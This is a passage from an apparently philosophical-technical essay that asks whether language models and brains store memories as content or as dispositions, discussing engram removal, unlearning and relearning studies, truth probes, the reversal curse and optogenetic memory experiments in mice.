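In Llama, the engrams were large relative to the original weights mainly in the query and key weights, which control which tokens attention heads attend to, and in the gate weights, which control how strongly MLP units respond. Removing the engrams from these weights alone gave the same overall score as removing them from every layer (0.819). Leaving these weights out of the removal reduced the score to 0.238. Kwon and colleagues infer that the memory is located in these weights. But these weights largely determine which inputs have an effect,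 so removing the engram may stop the cue from working without deleting the content it would have retrieved. ROME, by contrast, edits the matrix that produces an MLP layer's output.

### A content or a family of cues?

The engram's definition refers to a set of inputs, not a proposition. The two-weight layer can show why this matters if we add a third input, which is active when the text uses Jordan's nickname, "Air Jordan", and assume that training has also linked the nickname to basketball. The name is now (1, 1, 0), Williams is (1, −1, 0) and the nickname is (0, 0, 1). The target set still contains only the name, and the reference set only Williams.

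| | Weights | Name | Williams | Nickname |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | (0, 2, 2) | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| Engram | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| What remains | (−1, 1, 2) | 0 | −2 | 2 |

In this layer, the engram meets all four criteria for the inputs that define it. But after its removal, the layer still classifies Jordan as a basketball player when the text uses his nickname, so the formula has isolated only the response to one cue. If the researcher adds the nickname to the target set, the engram becomes (1, 1, 2) and removing it deletes both responses, but the researcher must already know that the two cues refer to the same man.

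The formula can also remove too much. Suppose the layer has another output, "is American", with the weights (2, 0, 0), so that both Jordan and Williams score 2. The engram for Jordan's name in this row is (1, 1, 0), and removing it lowers his score from 2 to 0. The filter S⁺(S⁺ + S⁻)^† depends only on the inputs, so it treats every output the same way and removes Jordan's nationality along with his sport. Kwon and colleagues show that removing an engram is a special case of a general editing formula, in which the desired response to the target inputs is zero.

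Choosing inputs carefully can reduce this problem. Kwon and colleagues removed the engram for glasses from a network that reconstructs photographs of faces. The glasses disappeared, but the face remained recognisably the same person's. Presumably this works because faces with and without glasses share most other features, so the reference set protects those features. For Jordan, a researcher could use prompts about his sport as targets and prompts about his nationality as references, if the two kinds of prompt produce different activations.

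In the picture experiments, the researchers computed the engram for a class from training pictures, and removing it also affected test pictures of that class. The network must therefore process different cats in a similar way, so the target set is more than an arbitrary list. Anyone who thinks that content depends on how a network groups its inputs could take this as some evidence of content. But pictures can't settle the matter, because cats are both what activates the engram and what it is supposed to be about. A better test would use one fact and several cues that have little in common.

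An engram in this sense is closer to a disposition, like De Brigard's trace, than to a stored proposition. Still, one such disposition can be removed while most others stay in place, which is more separation than Ramsey and colleagues thought possible. Kwon and colleagues discuss neither Ramsey and colleagues' argument nor De Brigard's account, so applying them to this method is an inference.

It is also unclear whether the extracted part is a trace of learning. On the causal theory of memory, a trace has to come from the experience, but the formula uses the whole trained matrix, whatever produced it. When Kwon and colleagues used only the change in Llama caused by training on the made-up facts, the overall score fell from 0.818 to 0.446, and the score for word-for-word recall rose from 0.028 to 0.617. They attribute this to errors that accumulate because editing one layer changes the input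 to the next, so the result doesn't show that training left no separable trace. They accept that their method identifies a part of the finished network by its function and does not reconstruct what the network learned at a particular time.

### Splitting the weights without choosing the cues

Some researchers split a network's weights into parts without first choosing target inputs. Kwon and colleagues describe two such methods from 2025. Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, by Braun and colleagues, uses gradients to work out how much each part of the weights contributes to an output. According to Kwon and colleagues, it is very sensitive to its settings and doesn't scale to large networks. Bushnaq and colleagues designed Stochastic Parameter Decomposition, which learns a set of rank-one parts, to address these problems.

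These methods come closer to searching for the hidden code that Ramsey and colleagues could not rule out, because the parts come from the network and the researcher interprets them afterwards. But Kwon and colleagues object that earlier methods of this kind do not give a unique set of parts. If two different splits describe the same weights equally well, it is hard to argue that either is how the network itself separates its propositions. Kwon and colleagues' formula gives a unique answer, but only after someone has chosen the inputs.

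A convincing code would also have to account for Clouseau's inference. Researchers could train a model on one fact about a hotel and another about a train, find the part of the weights that corresponds to each, and ask the model whether the butler is lying. If removing the hotel part sometimes changed the answer and removing the train part changed it other times, the two facts would be separate causes in the sense Ramsey and colleagues require. Neither the editing experiments nor the engram experiments test this, because they involve retrieving one fact at a time.

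## Does content remain when the usual cue fails?

Removing an engram may stop a cue from working without deleting the fact the cue would have retrieved. To find out whether the fact is still there, researchers can try to retrieve it another way. If the network still stores the fact, some method should recover it even when ordinary questions fail. The difficulty is making sure that the method doesn't supply the fact itself.

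### Answers that a model recognises but never gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for facts that a probe can find in a language model even though the model doesn't state them. They gave three models with 7 to 9 billion weights about 1,700 questions, such as who makes a certain product or wrote a certain book. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each model and added the right answer if it had not come up. A linear probe, trained on other questions, then used the model's activations for the question and each answer together to score how likely that answer was to be right.

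Their measure of knowledge, K, is the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right one scores higher. For example, one question asked who makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its number with a BMW engine. Two of the six candidate answers were right ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four were wrong, which makes eight pairs. Gemma 2 was most likely to answer "BMW", then "Volvo", and least likely to answer "Volvo Buses". The right answer therefore scored higher in only three pairs, so K was 3/8. The probe scored both right answers above all the wrong ones, so its K was 1.

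In every model and for every type of question, the probe had a higher K than any score based on the model's outputs. The gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. The output scores included asking the model directly whether a given answer was true, so the difference between recognising an answer and producing one can't fully explain the gap. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

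The probe can't have learned these facts in its own training, but its input contained the answer, so the network only had to indicate that this answer was right. In the most striking cases, the researchers supplied only the right answer, and the model generated all the other candidates. The test would be stronger if they had also supplied wrong answers that the model was as unlikely to give as the right one.

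### When a cue gives the answer away

Philosophers of memory have a similar problem with prompting. On Martin and Deutscher's causal theory, Roger still remembers a magic show after Lane reminds him of it, as long as a trace of the show contributes to his recall. But the more Lane tells him, the less there is for a trace to contribute.

Applying this to language models is an inference, but in models the contribution of the cue can be quantified. Suppose a question has 64 equally likely answers, all cities. Identifying the right one takes log2 64 = 6 bits. A cue that the name starts with "P" might leave four cities, so the cue supplies 4 bits and the model must supply the other 2. If Paris is the only city on the list with that initial, the cue supplies all 6 bits, and a model that never learned the fact would also get the answer right. To measure what a network contributes, one should therefore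 give the same cue to a network that never learned the fact and see how much worse it does.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) used a strong cue without this comparison. The study took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave 13 models the original text, typically about 100 words, up to the point where the answer appears. A fact counts as "encoded" if the model can then complete the text, or answer a question about it, correctly more than half the time. It counts as "known" only if the model meets the same standard on four questions without the text, two of which reverse the fact by asking for its subject. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning first. Across all the models, reasoning allowed them to recall 40% to 65% of the facts they encoded but could not recall directly.

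Part of this gap comes from the definitions. If a model had an 80% chance of passing each test, whatever the cue, and the results were independent, it would pass at least one of the two encoding tests 96% of the time (1 − 0.2²) but all four knowledge tests only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). In practice, a model that passes one test of a fact is more likely to pass the others, so the definitions widen the gap by less than this. Calderon and colleagues also chose facts that are hard to guess from the text, although 100 words about a subject may still rule out many answers.

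A much smaller cue can also work. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) started the model's answer with the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue. They tested 16 models on general-knowledge questions in English and counted only answers of two or more tokens, so that the cue was never the whole answer. This token corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors, while a random token made every model less accurate.

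One experiment paired questions of the same type and swapped the first tokens of their answers, to separate what the cue supplies from what the network supplies. A question whose answer is Paris might get "P" in one run and "L", for London, in another. The model gave the two tokens about equal probability, and the right one was not among its top choices. If all the information about the answer came from the cue, the model should have continued with equal confidence after either token. But four models were more confident after the right token in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance.

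On average, then, the weights contribute something the cue does not. But a model that had stored only that the city was French would also rank "P" above "L", so the result doesn't show that the network had retained the whole fact.

### Training on some facts and testing on others

Developers sometimes adjust a trained model's weights to make it lose dangerous or private information, which they call unlearning. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, wanted to know whether these methods remove information or only make it harder to reach. Their standard for removal is strict. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning has removed this date, the weights should be no different, in any predictable way, from what they would have been if the year had been 1949. Writing Y for the answer and U(θ) for the weights after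 unlearning,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0.

Nobody can directly calculate whether a large model still contains a fact, so one study tested for it indirectly. It applied unlearning to a set of facts, retrained the model on four-fifths of them (628 questions), and then tested it on the remaining fifth (157 questions). If unlearning had taught the model to suppress such facts in general, retraining it on some of them might undo the suppression and recover the rest.

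For this to work, the two groups of facts must be independent. If the retraining set said that a war ended in 1918, and a test question asked when the peace treaty was signed, retraining would supply most of the answer. Real facts are often connected like this. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (Shah, Hu and Le, 2025) studied facts about Harry Potter and US senators, and found that models recalled a fact more often the more entangled it was with their other knowledge (correlations of 0.39 to 0.51). To avoid such connections, Deeb and Roger included a set of invented people with random years of birth, so that one person's year can't be inferred from another's.

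Even with independent facts, retraining teaches the model other useful things, such as the format of the questions or which years are common. The right control is therefore a model that never learned any of the birth years and gets the same retraining. Its score on the test questions can't come from memory. Its best score was 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

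For each unlearning method, Deeb and Roger calculated

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after retraining.

They tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. For facts from the model's original training, such as the years of historical events, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method, as long as unlearning had done little harm to the model's other abilities. Guessing can't explain a rate that high unless the original model was close to guessing. If the original model got 60% right, for instance, a model that guessed would have a recovery rate of 25/60, or 42%. The control is weaker for these facts, though, because nobody has a Llama 3 that never read about them.

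The birth years, which have the right control, gave mixed results. The recovery rate was high for one unlearning method but below 35% for the other two. If the original model knew nearly all the birth years, the model that never learned them would have a rate of about 32%, so those two methods may have removed almost everything. Deeb and Roger had taught the model the birth years in an extra round of training, and they suspect that changes made this way are easier to undo. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) also found that unlearning removes knowledge from the original training more slowly than knowledge added later, in models that handle both text and images.

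Deeb and Roger also built a model in which unlearning could not remove the birth years. They taught it the years by training only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy on the targeted years fell to 35%, but retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the others to 83%. The test can therefore detect facts that remain in the weights. A negative result is less informative, because each fact might be hidden in a different way, and retraining on some would then not reveal the others.

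### Recovery with less help

Researchers have since recovered erased facts with less and less outside help. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) describes small logical rules that returned after a network trained on unrelated rules. The weights tended to move along the same line as during the erasure, so the paper considers random drift a poor explanation. However, "unrelated" training can still have something in common with the lost material. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes such recovery in language models to syntax.

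Changing only the prompt leaves the weights fixed, so the model can't relearn a fact through further training. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that emphasising the key words in a question recovered about twice as many "unlearned" facts as sampling answers at random. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that questions requiring several steps of reasoning often recovered facts better than direct ones. But a model can sometimes infer a missing fact from others that unlearning left intact, so a correct answer to an indirect question doesn't prove that the fact itself survived.

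Rewording the question can also show that unlearning was incomplete. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) tested models that seemed to have forgotten certain facts when prompted with the wordings used in unlearning. On new wordings, their average loss was 2.82 nats lower than that of a model that had never learned the facts, which corresponds to giving the facts about 17 times the probability.

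In the clearest case, a network partly recovered lost facts without being retrained on them or given a different prompt. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a small transformer on biographies of two groups of invented people. Details such as home towns and employers came from one half of a list for group A and from the other half for group B. They then trained the network only on new people, whose details came from B's half. Recall of group A's details collapsed, partly recovered during this training, and later declined slowly.

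Their explanation is that learning the new facts at first changes the scores for all the old facts in the same way. Suppose that, for a question about someone in group A, the network gives "Boston" a score of 5, "Leeds" 2 and "Osaka" 3, and only Osaka is in B's half of the list. If the new training adds 4 to the score of every answer in that half, the scores become 5, 2 and 7, and the network answers "Osaka". Boston still scores higher than Leeds, so the network has kept what distinguished this person from others in the group. Subtracting the 4 makes "Boston" the answer again.

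In the small transformer, removing the shared change eliminated the collapse and left only the slow decline. Further training also reversed much of the change once the network had learned the new facts individually. By then the shared component was a hindrance, because transformers regularly rescale their activations to a standard size, and a large shared component leaves less room for what is specific to each fact.

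Palit and colleagues then trained OLMo 2 1B, a small language model, on new facts and removed a single direction from the change in each weight matrix. This restored most of the old facts that the model had stopped recalling, while removing a random direction of the same size did nothing. Finding the direction requires a copy of the original weights, which carry the old facts, so the edit may have put them back. The recovery during training doesn't have this weakness, because neither the researchers nor the new data supplied anything about group A.

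Other evidence that forgotten material survives is harder to interpret. *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) reports that replacing only a network's final classifier restored 75.7% of a lost ability. But a new classifier is a kind of probe and may have learned part of the task. When the researchers instead tried to recover the ability by moving the weights towards their earlier values, accuracy stayed near chance.

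### Blocked access and blocked dispositions

A defender of storage can argue that the network was never taught the facts about group A again, so they must have remained in the weights while it was giving wrong answers. On this reading, a successful cue, a round of retraining or a subtraction restores access to content that the network had kept.

But dispositions can also survive being blocked. Sugar coated in wax won't dissolve in water, yet it is still soluble and will dissolve once the wax is off. Similarly, a defender of dispositions can say that the new training blocked the network's disposition to answer "Boston" and that removing the shared change unblocked it. On this view, a different prompt that succeeds triggers the same disposition in another way.

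These results rule out a very simple dispositional view, on which knowing a fact is just the tendency to answer the usual question correctly. They are compatible with De Brigard's view, on which the trace is a disposition to re-create an internal pattern. Palit and colleagues found that the activations for group A barely changed relative to one another during the collapse, so the usual cue was still producing patterns that distinguished the people in the group. The failure was in the last step, which turns a pattern into an answer.

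### Memories that light brings back

Salehjahromi and colleagues recommend comparing brains and language models by the questions researchers can test experimentally in both, rather than by their anatomy. Neuroscientists studying amnesia have also asked whether content remains when the usual cue fails. In mice, researchers can label the cells active during learning and later switch them on directly.

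Ryan writes in *Where is the engram* that "lost" memories may still be present but out of reach in many patients with amnesia. This idea draws on an experiment that Ryan and four colleagues published in 2015. They gave mice electric shocks in a box and made the hippocampal cells that were active at the time sensitive to blue light. Some of the mice then received a drug that blocks the production of new proteins, which the brain needs to stabilise a memory. When the mice returned to the box the next day, the drugged mice froze in fear much less than the others. A day later, in a different box, blue light made both groups freeze to a similar degree. But when the mice returned to the original box the day after that, the drugged mice still froze less.

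Light carries no information about boxes or shocks, so it can't have supplied the content of the fear memory. The labels do carry some information, because they mark which cells were active in the box. But control mice that had labelled cells and had never received a shock didn't freeze under the light, so the labels alone weren't enough to cause freezing. These mice are equivalent to a language model that never learned the facts. The light doesn't seem to have retaught the mice the fear either, since the original box still failed to bring back the memory a day later.

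A similar experiment concerns the memories that animals naturally lose as they grow up. *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* describes mice that received shocks at 17 days old. Light made these mice freeze at 63 days, but had no such effect on mice that had never received shocks.

Using light to reactivate a memory may sometimes also cause new learning. Sleep-deprived mice can fail to recognise a mouse they have met before. Two days after researchers reactivated the labelled cells, the mice seemed to recognise the other mouse without further light. *Restoring access to long-term social recognition memories disrupted by sleep deprivation* suggests that the reactivation may itself act as "a learning-like event". If so, later recall could depend partly on a trace that the experiment created.

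A pattern of connections seems to have survived the drug in the 2015 experiment. The drug kept synapses, the junctions between neurons, from strengthening as they usually do, but labelled cells in one part of the hippocampus were still more likely to connect to labelled cells in the next. *What is memory?* proposes that these connections store the memory and that stronger synapses make it retrievable.

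De Brigard's account suggests a different interpretation, although applying it here is an inference. The labelled cells could be part of an index that reactivates other parts of the brain without storing the content itself. On this reading, the natural cue no longer reached the index, and the light replaced that cue. The surviving connections would then be the physical basis of a disposition.

### Memories that a flash makes readable

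People can also hold something in mind for a few seconds without any activity that a decoder can detect. Some neuroscientists think that temporary changes in synapses hold the information during these "activity-silent" periods. To test this, they present the same neutral stimulus, or "ping", whatever the person is remembering. *‘Activity-silent’ working memory in prefrontal cortex* explains that if the memory has changed how the network responds, identical pings should produce different activity for different memories.

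In *Dynamic hidden states underlying working memory guided behaviour* (2017), Wolff, Jochim and colleagues found that pings made silent memories decodable from electrical recordings of the brain. The ping was the same for every memory, so it could not have supplied the content. The hidden states revealed by the pings also predicted how well people did on the memory task.

The main objection is that the memories may not have been silent. Barbosa, Lozano-Soldevilla and Compte (2021), in *Pinging the brain with visual impulses*, reanalysed the same data. Like Wolff and colleagues, they could not use the raw voltage before the ping to decode a memory that the person was not attending to. But they could decode it from alpha power, the strength of a slow rhythm in the recordings, so brain activity already reflected the memory before the ping.

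A ping might only make an existing signal clearer. Suppose two memories produce average signals of 1 and −1, with random noise that has a standard deviation of 10. A decoder that checks whether the signal is positive or negative will be right 54% of the time. If the ping reduces the noise to 2, the decoder will be right 69% of the time, even though the signal is no stronger. *Behaviorally irrelevant feature matching increases neural and behavioral working memory readout* (2022) treats this as one of two competing explanations. The other is that the ping disturbs a network whose connections hold the memory.

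If the objection is right, these data don't show that an unattended memory can survive without activity, so we can't use them to determine whether its content was stored or only re-created. If the ping does reveal a silent memory, the result still poses a problem for the idea that a trace is a disposition to return to an earlier pattern. The earlier *Revealing hidden states in visual working memory using electroencephalography* found no evidence that a decoder trained on the brain's response to the original stimulus also worked on its response to the ping. The ping seems to have revealed what people were remembering without bringing back the brain activity from when they first saw it.

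## Does the same content return whatever the cue?

When one cue brings back a fact that another cue did not, the network must have retained something about the fact. A stricter test is to cue the same item in several ways and compare the answers. If the network stores the item, every cue that reaches it should bring back the same content, whereas if the network rebuilds a pattern for each cue, the content may vary, as it often does when people reconstruct a memory.

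### The same answer with different evidence behind it

Two answers can agree now and still come apart later. Suppose a coin has an unknown chance of landing heads. An ideal observer who starts with no preference for any value, and then sees k heads in n tosses, gives the next toss a probability of heads of

p = (k + 1)/(n + 2).

An observer who has seen 1 head in 2 tosses and another who has seen 20 heads in 40 both estimate the probability of heads at 0.5. Their beliefs have the same content, but the second has more weight, so another head moves the first observer's estimate to 3/5, or 0.60, and the second's only to 22/43, or 0.51.

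*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models with 8 to 397 billion weights. The researchers gave the models evidence about a coin in one of four forms: the full sequence of tosses, a count of heads and tails, a source's report of the probability of heads, or an instruction to assume a certain probability. The sequence and the count should lead to the same belief, because the order of the tosses doesn't matter. The researchers then asked either how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses or how probable heads was on the next toss, two questions with the same answer apart from scale.

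To find the weight of a belief, they added m new tosses, usually 16, and asked again. They varied the share of heads in the old evidence (π) and in the new (κ), then fitted

new prediction = c + aπ + Sκ.

Here a measures how much of the old belief remains, S measures how strongly the model responds to the new tosses, and c is a constant. The weight is

w = m × a/S.

For an ideal observer with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, a is 0.780 and S is 0.195, so w = 16 × 0.780/0.195 = 64, the number of tosses behind the old belief. A model with a = 0.55 and S = 0.35 gives w = 25, so it gives the 64 old tosses the weight of only 25.

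Across the nine models, 64 tosses were worth between 20 and 53 when the model saw the record and between 9 and 151 when it saw the summary. These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | Next 100: record | Next 100: summary | Next toss: record | Next toss: summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
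| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Larger models did not get closer to 64. In the three largest models, the record and the summary had about equal weight when the question was about the next toss, but both weights were far too low.

Li and colleagues made a more direct comparison that doesn't need the formula. In six models, they picked records and summaries of 64 tosses that led to nearly the same answer about the next toss, then added the same 16 tosses to each. In four models, the answer moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far with the summary as with the record. In a fifth, it moved 2.5 times as far with the record as with the summary. The two answers moved equally far only in Qwen3-32B, but when the question was about the next 100 tosses, that model gave the summary five times the weight of the record.

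Changing only the question could greatly change how Llama-3.1-8B weighed a source's report of the coin's probability against new tosses. When the question was about the next 100 tosses, the new tosses had no effect on its answer. When the question was about the next toss, the report carried as much weight as 54 tosses.

### Do the models keep a count?

Li and colleagues propose that these models estimate the answer again from the text they can attend to each time a question arrives, rather than keeping a count of their evidence. The weight of a belief would then depend on what the model picks up in that reading. This resembles the earlier finding that CodeLlama gathers the facts about a box when asked about it, instead of keeping a running record.

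Researchers tested whether a running count survives in the activations by hiding the first 48 of 64 tosses from everything that came after the record. Llama-3.1-8B had already processed the last 16 tosses with the first 48 in view, so the activations at those 16 could have kept a count. But the record's influence on the prediction fell to 0.34 of its previous value, and its weight fell to 0.29. Copying the activations at the end of a long record into a short one didn't add weight either. In Qwen3.8-27B, the short record was still worth about 2 tosses after the copying, compared with 21 for the long one. The researchers note that hiding the tosses does not rule out a separate store for the weight.

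Writing the count down made a large difference. When three of the models reasoned before answering, they wrote out the number of heads and tails, and 64 tosses were then worth 58 to 67 in either form. The answers followed the written count even when it was wrong. Qwen3.8-27B made 183 miscounts that should have changed its answer, and its answer fitted the miscount in 179 of them.

The proposal may not hold for every model. With reasoning switched off, Google's Gemini 4 Argon gave both forms a weight of 58 to 64, although it still reasoned on 5% of the prompts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave the record about the right weight (67 to 72) but the summary too little (39 to 49). Outsiders can't see what these models compute before they reply, so they may keep a count or work one out without showing it.

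All the evidence about the coin was in the prompt, so these experiments are better evidence about activations than about what the model's weights store. They also show that varying answers don't prove that nothing is stored, since the full record stayed in the prompt throughout and the weight still changed with the question. The models seem to lack a stored result of having read that record.

A similar experiment could test the weights. Li and colleagues suggest training one model on examples of tosses and another directly on the probability until both make the same prediction, then checking whether new evidence changes both predictions at the same rate.

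### Probes for truth

For facts stored in the weights, we can instead compare how a probe labels a statement and its negation. If a model stores the fact that the earth orbits the sun, a probe for truth should label "The earth orbits the sun" true and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" false.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that an early kind of truth probe failed this test. They trained probes on LLaMA 30b with true and false statements about animals, cities and other subjects, then tested them on scientific facts. The probes were right 81% to 83% of the time, but only 37% to 41% of the time on negated versions of such facts, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only between 53% and 60%.

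A probe that ignored the word "not" would be wrong about the negation of almost every statement it had classified correctly, so it would score about 18%. These probes scored higher, but they seem to have relied heavily on something other than truth, such as whether the words in a statement usually go together.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that when probes fail on negated statements, the problem is mainly in the network rather than the probe. They trained simple probes on positive statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes succeeded on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B, and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. However, success meant only that a true statement was more likely than not to score higher than a false one.

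Even that low standard can be harder to meet than it looks. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained a classifier on the wording of statements like "Seven is larger than two", without any activations, and tested it on statements with "smaller than". It got every one wrong, presumably because the larger number comes first in true "larger than" statements and last in true "smaller than" statements. Earlier researchers reported that truth probes on this test were right 7% of the time with a 13-billion-weight model and 55% with a 70-billion-weight one. The 55% is close to what guessing would achieve, but far above the wording classifier's 0%.

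A probe can also fail when the network represents truth accurately. Suppose one activation is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. Another is 2 if the statement would be true with any "not" removed, and −2 otherwise. The two always agree on positive statements, so a probe trained only on those might learn the coefficients (1, 2). For the true statement "Paris is not in Germany", the activations are (1, −2) and the weighted sum is 1 − 4 = −3, so the probe classifies it as false. It will misclassify every other negated statement too. A probe trained on both kinds of statement would learn to ignore the second activation.

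*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one of five types of truth worked on the other four but failed to detect lies told to please the user. A probe trained on all the types of data together worked on all of them, so there was a more general direction that the narrower probes had not found.

Other recent results are mixed:

- *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) used more than 2,000 probes on four families of models. True and false statements became harder to separate as rewording made them less like the models' training text.
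- *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that probes for medical answers had trouble with negation and new data sets, but mostly coped with changes between formal and informal language.
- *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that telling a model to judge whether a statement is true changed the direction that probes picked out. Probes trained on arithmetic then worked better on some other tasks, though probes still failed to transfer to harder ones.

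The last result is the most relevant to reconstruction, because an instruction that adds no facts changed the pattern that carries the information. The other failures could mean that the model re-creates a different pattern for each wording, or that researchers trained the probe on too few wordings.

### Facts learned in one direction

Questioning the model directly avoids the problems with probes. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", each in 30 wordings. When the description always came before the name, as in this example, the model could name the person from the description 96.7% of the time. When the name always came first, it never could, and it didn't even give the right name more probability than a random one. Training on other facts in both orders didn't help.

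A similar pattern appeared with real people. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given one of those parents, it named the child only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in the training data. The models could easily reverse a fact stated in the prompt.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that not every sentence can be reversed. Paris is a city, but a question that asks for the name of a city has many correct answers. In the GPT-3 experiment, each description referred to only one person, so the reversed questions had definite answers.

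Different training can largely solve the problem. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text twice, once in the normal order and once with the words reversed but names kept intact. Another method hides words anywhere in a sentence and trains the model to fill them in.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, asked whether a model trained to predict hidden words stores a fact once or separately for each direction. On three data sets, models trained with two versions of this method answered between 17% and 100% of reversed questions correctly. When the researchers never hid the name that answers the reversed question during training, the score fell to 0% on all three. The models needed practice predicting the name from the rest of the fact, so the training may have taught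 them a separate link for the reverse direction.

The activations just before the answer also suggested two links. A fact and its reverse produced very different patterns. A linear probe could not distinguish the step from a fact to its reverse from the step to another fact, which was either unrelated or about the same subject, depending on the training method. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the results are consistent with separate entries for the two directions, though they can't rule out a non-linear connection. However, the patterns just before two different answers might differ even if both answers came from a single item in the weights, so the result with the hidden names is better evidence for two links than the activations are.

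### Four standards for a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four standards for deciding whether a pattern inside a model is like a belief. A pattern can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

- **Accuracy:** the decoded beliefs are mostly true on subjects where the model should know the truth.
- **Coherence:** the beliefs are roughly consistent with one another, extend to combinations of sentences, and don't change when someone rewords a sentence without changing its meaning.
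- **Uniformity:** the same method of decoding works for different subjects.
- **Use:** the model uses the pattern, in the way one would use a belief, to decide what to output.

The truth probes from 2023 were fairly accurate but not coherent. Later probes are more coherent in larger models, and they can be fairly uniform if researchers train them on varied data. Testing probes on reworded statements doesn't establish that the model uses the information they detect.

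A model that accepts a fact but not the same fact stated in reverse is incoherent. It should judge "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" to be both true or both false, and if it believes Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother, it should believe that he is her son.

The coin experiments show a gap in the standards. A record and a summary can lead to the same answer now, which looks coherent, but to different answers after new evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein don't settle what to require of beliefs over time, but they think it may be reasonable to require some stability while a model processes a single prompt.

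A test of use can miss the same problem, because an edit can change a model's next output without giving it a belief that persists through new evidence. Li and colleagues edited activations so that two models made the prediction that a different record of tosses would have produced. After 16 new tosses, at most 12% of the edit's effect remained in Llama-3.1-8B and 24% in Qwen3-8B, compared with 42% and 43% of the differences due to real records. Replacing the new tosses with a passage about a town library did not weaken the edit. In a third model, Qwen3.8-27B, the edit's effect lasted at least as well as that of a real record.

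A network that fails the standards may still store something. Herrmann and Levinstein include uniformity partly because it is useful to researchers. They accept that a model would still have beliefs in some sense if it tracked the truth differently for each subject.

### Failures that could tell the two views apart

Someone who thinks networks store content can reply that a stored item may be retrievable from some cues and not others. A printed phone book lists everyone's number by name, but it is very hard to use it to find the name that goes with a number.

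Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5, without reasoning, recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. But when the questions were multiple-choice, reversed ones were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models tested. They conclude that models know the connection in both directions and only have trouble recalling it.

This conclusion goes further than the evidence. A multiple-choice question includes the right name, so the model can start from that name. If the question asks which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club and lists Oasis as an option, the model only needs a link from Oasis to the club. Reasoning, which reduced GPT-5's gap from 9 points to 2, might work the same way if the model thinks of several bands and checks each one. A link in one direction could therefore explain both results.

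The reply must rule out some results, or it could explain any failure. If several cues lead to one stored item, some may fail to reach it, but they should not bring back different contents. A model that has wrongly stored Michael Jordan as a tennis player should answer "tennis" whether the question uses his name or his nickname. When a cue fails completely, the model should do no better than one that never learned the fact. If the model reconstructs the content, the content can change with the cue. The coin experiments fit reconstruction, since the models always had an answer but its weight depended on the question. GPT-3's failures with the invented people look more like a cue failing to reach a stored item, because the right name was no more probable than a random one.

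Another test is to change a model's answer to one cue and see whether its answers to other cues change too. They should if all the cues depend on one stored item, but if each cue has its own link, researchers must change each answer separately. When an edit changes the answer to a question but not to its reverse, that suggests separate links, though an edit may not resemble ordinary learning. A fairer test would take facts that a model has learned in both directions, train it on a new answer in one direction, and check whether the answer in the other direction changes.

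Even if the same content returned whatever the cue, that would not refute every dispositional view. Suppose the eight-unit Hopfield network is cued with the first four values of pattern A, with the other units set to 0. The first four units then each receive an input of 2 and the last four an input of −4, so all of A returns. The last four values bring back the first four just as well, and subtracting A from the weights removes both abilities. De Brigard can say that the network has one disposition that several cues trigger. The test would count only against the view that a network has a separate disposition for each cue.

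## Is the right disposition already stored content?

A disposition that brings back the same content from several cues does much of what a stored item is supposed to do. One could therefore argue that having such a disposition is the same as storing the content, and that the two main views describe the same facts in different words. Philosophers have had a similar argument about belief, because people hold most of their beliefs for years but seldom think about them.

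### Active and inactive beliefs

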